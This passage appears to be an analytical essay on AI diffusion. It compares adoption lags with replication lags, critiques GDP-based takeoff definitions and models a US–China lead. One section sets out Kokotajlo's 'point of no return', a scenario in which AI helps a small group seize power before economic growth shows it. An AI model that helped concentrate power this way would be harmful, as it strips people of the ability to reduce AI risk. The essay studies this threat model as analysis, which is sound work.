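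Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety does not depend on slow adoption. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explain that their argument about misuse differs from their argument about jobs. They think governments should make society more resilient to dangerous AI instead of trying to stop its spread. They say trying to stop it is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. A short replication lag supports this view, since restricting one developer would protect people for only a few months. Narayanan has also said the idea of an arms race "verges on absurd", partly because the knowledge needed to build powerful models spreads quickly. He and Kapoor therefore expect slow adoption and fast replication.

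*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that advanced AI would not be slow to diffuse and that AI progress has no strict speed limits. Current evidence on firms favours Narayanan and Kapoor, since firms have taken years to adopt AI and longer to profit from it. That evidence is a weaker guide to future systems that could redesign a company's work themselves.

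AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but another critic, oliviahelens, argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that it does not follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is sound with respect to capability. If firms take 15 years to put a new capability to work, its effect on output will be gradual even if the capability appeared overnight, so gradual effects are weak evidence that progress at the frontier is gradual.

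### Using GDP to date takeoff

Some forecasters have defined takeoff by its effect on the economy. Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one year. Kokotajlo has argued against such definitions because economic growth lags AI capability, and something much more important could happen during the lag.

He calls this the point of no return, the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Suppose that in 2030 a laboratory builds AI that could both speed up the economy and help a small group take power. If it takes five years to deploy AI widely enough to affect growth and one year to take power, the point of no return comes in 2031 and growth accelerates in 2035. With a four-month doubling time, the frontier would have gone through 15 doublings before takeoff appeared in the growth figures.

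Kokotajlo gives several reasons power might shift before economic growth speeds up. An AI system that costs a million dollars a day would be too expensive for most jobs but could be worth it as an adviser to a political faction. Speeding up the world economy may require new factories and products, and established companies would compete against them. Governments could also keep their best AI for themselves.

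Kokotajlo supports this with the history of European empires. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output did not start growing much faster until about 1850. Anyone watching only output would have dated the shift in power about 150 years too late. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this comparison, and he thinks the point of no return could also come years after growth speeds up.

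Kokotajlo says he sometimes hears that transformative AI must be more than five years away because AI would otherwise already be having large economic effects. The same delay undermines this argument. The lack of large effects would be good evidence that transformative AI is far off if firms adopted AI within months, but at the current pace it will take until about 2031 for half of American firms to use it.

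Instead of GDP, Kokotajlo proposes judging takeoff by whether there are warning shots, how varied AI systems are, how worried people are, how many projects are near the frontier and how strange the world has become. He concedes that these are hard to define precisely. Statisticians already measure GDP, and it remains the better measure for someone who wants to know when AI will raise living standards.

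### How slow adoption can still affect a race

The strongest defence of using adoption lags is that a lead is worth little until the leader uses it. A country whose army, factories and government do not use AI gains little power from having the best model. Let L be the replication lag, and let a_L and a_F be the time that leader and follower take to put a capability to work after they have it. The leader's advantage in use is then

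lead in use = L + a_F − a_L

Suppose that China is six months behind the United States in building models, and that the United States takes ten years to use a new capability throughout its economy. If China takes nine years, the American lead in use is 6 + 108 − 120 = −6 months, so China finishes six months earlier. A 10 percent difference in adoption time outweighs the replication lag here, which supports Ding and Asia Times. If China could buy the American models, its replication lag would not matter for use.

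But only the difference between the two adoption times matters in this formula. If both countries take ten years, or both take 45, the lead in use is still six months. Slow adoption in both countries delays when the lead takes effect but doesn't lengthen it. For capabilities that need few users, such as hacking, adoption could take weeks, so the replication lag would make up most of the lead.

Slow adoption could also slow the race by reducing the money for training, since developers will eventually have to spend less on computing power if customers are slow to buy. Coefficient Giving notes that investors are putting trillions of dollars into AI and that AI companies will need to earn even more for those investments to pay off. Narayanan argues in his slides that people adopt AI at human speed and that this limits the pace of innovation.

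This is plausible, but lower spending would affect the doubling time more directly than the replication lag. If it stretched everyone's doubling time from four months to eight, a four-month lead would make the leader 1.4 times as capable as the follower instead of twice as capable. The lag would shrink if the leader relied on sales while a government funded the follower, and grow if the follower ran out of money first. Estimating the change would require knowing each developer's finances, which an average adoption lag does not provide. Investors also pay in advance, so slow adoption may take years to have an effect. So far the frontier has kept rising by about 14 ECI points a year, although most American firms do not use AI.

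Distillation links the two lags more closely, because it depends on access to the leader's model. In 2023, ChinaTalk pointed out that no American law stopped companies such as Google or Anthropic from selling access to their models in China. Selling a model widely shortens the adoption lag and makes distillation easier, so the two lags may well fall together.

However, a rival needs only a few accounts to distill a leader's model, so it makes little difference whether 5 or 50 percent of the firms in its country use AI. A country where hardly anyone uses AI can still have a laboratory close to the frontier. Distillation does depend on the leader selling access. If the leader kept its best model for internal use, customers everywhere would have to wait for it and rivals could not train on its answers. Both lags would then lengthen, though neither would cause the other.

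Fast replication can also speed up adoption, as it did in China after DeepSeek released its chatbot. According to the Lowy Institute article, Chinese open-weight models also have customers abroad, including some American technology companies. A follower that never takes the lead can still shorten the wait for users whom the leader does not serve or who cannot afford its prices.
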